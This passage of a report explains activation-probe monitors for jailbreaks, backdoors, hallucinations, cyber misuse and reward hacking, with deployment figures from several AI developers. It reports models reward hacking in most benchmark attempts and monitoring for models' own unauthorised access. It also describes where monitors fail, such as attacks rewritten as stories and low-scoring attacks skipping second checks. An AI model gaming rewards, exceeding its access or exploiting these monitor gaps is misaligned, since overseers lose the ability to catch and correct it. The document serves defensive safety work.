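A backdoor is part of the model, so refusing one triggered prompt does not remove it. If a backdoor alarm is correct, the operator should withdraw the model and return to a trusted version. Since this interrupts the service for every user, it makes sense to investigate first, for example by comparing the suspect model with a clean reference model, as Haselhorst and colleagues did.

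A hallucination alarm usually flags a doubtful answer to a legitimate question, so the system can look up the facts or show the answer with a warning. Obeso and colleagues found that refusing to answer can withhold many correct answers.

An operator can't choose the right response from an alarm that indicates only that something is "abnormal", because no single response suits all three failures. If the operator withdrew the model after every alarm, any user could take it offline by attempting a jailbreak. Adding a warning to instructions for a weapon would leave them just as usable. Refusing every flagged request would block many legitimate questions and wouldn't remove a backdoor.

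Separate detectors also allow separate thresholds. An operator might accept a 10% false-positive rate for an alarm that only triggers a quick fact check, but want 0.1% or less for one that causes a refusal. A general detector with one score and one threshold can't make this distinction.

Another option is to combine detectors for narrow concepts. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that looks for activation patterns linked to concepts such as "create content" and "personal information". Logical rules combine these concepts to detect a particular threat, such as phishing. Each alarm therefore indicates the kind of threat detected, but someone has to write a rule for each threat in advance.

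The responses also need different amounts of maintenance, because attackers who use jailbreaks or backdoors may adapt to a detector, while ordinary hallucinations involve no attacker.

### Adding a slower second check

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a probe flags 95% of jailbreaks and 5% of normal prompts, and a language model then reviews everything the probe flags. If the reviewer confirms 95% of the flagged jailbreaks and wrongly confirms 2% of the flagged normal prompts, then

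detection rate = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%

false-positive rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, nearly half of the final alarms are real, and the language model reads only about 5% of prompts.

The 2% error rate has to hold for the normal prompts that the probe wrongly flagged, which may be harder to judge than average. A second check therefore helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the probe classified a sentence about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency". A language model should easily correct this mistake. In the same work, a probe followed by a language model did better than either alone.

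Cunningham and colleagues tested whether probes and language-model classifiers make different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks, a probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the scores of a probe and a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

Designs differ in which cases they send to the second check. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, built at Anthropic, a second classifier reviews every exchange whose probe score exceeds a threshold. The system then combines the two scores:

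final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead use two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. This avoids using the language model on obvious attacks, but nothing corrects a false alarm above the upper threshold. In both designs, an attack that the probe scores low never reaches the second check, so the first threshold has to be low.

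A general detector would be more useful as a first stage than as the sole basis for a response. A false alarm would then only trigger a second check, which could also identify the type of failure. But the second check would need the right evidence for each type. A language model reading the text may recognise a jailbreak, but it has little chance of detecting a backdoor trigger that looks like an ordinary phrase, and it may need outside sources to identify a false answer.

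### What developers report about monitors in use

AI companies have built activation monitors mainly for narrow kinds of misuse. Besides the Anthropic and Google systems, a detailed example is the Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built for Reflection AI's Beam model and describe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Google's false-alarm figures in the table are for its selected probe without a second check.

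| Monitor | What it covers | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues (Anthropic) | Jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | At most about 0.05% of real queries | About 1/40 of the computation of an earlier classifier that read every exchange |
| Kramár and colleagues (Google) | Prompts seeking help with cyberattacks | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions | About 1/50 of Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, including second checks |
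| Alfano and colleagues (Reflection AI) | Requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model's assistance with them | 0.56% of harmless coding sessions | Output 0.6% slower with an extra processor, 4.8% slower without |

The false-alarm rates count different things on different data, so they aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's figure comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. That 0.05% includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate could be lower.

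Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got the model to answer most of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got it to answer all eight. The success rate was 0.005 per 1,000 attempts, compared with 0.019 for an older system. With only one success, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028, so this comparison is weak evidence that the new system is harder to break, though there is much stronger evidence that it uses less computation.

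Kramár and colleagues at Google set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as 10 times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The probe they selected missed 9% of short, plainly worded attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. If one prompt in 1,000 were a plainly worded attack and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, about 12% of the probe's alarms would be for real attacks.

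Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error rate than the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. Google has since used this work to deploy probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

Alfano and colleagues show how much detection can depend on the threshold. They divided long conversations with AI agents into sections and labelled each section as harmful or harmless. Their probe caught 93.1% of harmful sections when the threshold was chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, and 65.0% when the limit was 1%. They set these limits for whole conversations, which avoids false alarms adding up over many checks.

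Labelling each section also matters when deciding how to respond, because a system that blocks a harmful request should still let the model's refusal through. The probe flagged only 0.8% of sections in entirely harmless conversations, but 21% of the harmless sections in conversations that also contained harm. Alfano and colleagues inspected these apparent false alarms and found that many did seem harmful, so some labels may be wrong.

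In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it. Alfano and colleagues note that extending the probe to other harms, such as biological weapons, would require separate training data, policies and tests.

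OpenAI uses activation monitors to detect problems in its models' own behaviour as well as misuse by users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that run at every token and pass possible problems, such as unauthorised access or data theft, to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Probes need very little, so the later stages presumably account for most of this.

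For the most serious alarms during training and testing, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a milder response for the public. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before continuing, whereas a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. The company warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

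The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models did this in 50–96% of their attempts at common agent benchmarks. Because the failure is so common, most alarms would be correct even with a 15% false-positive rate. The probes also caught cases that language models missed when reading the model's written reasoning.

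Goodfire proposes either pausing a training run while the model is cheating or repairing the faulty task that rewards the cheating. Neither response would address a jailbreak, a backdoor or a false answer, so people using this monitor also need to know which failure it has detected.
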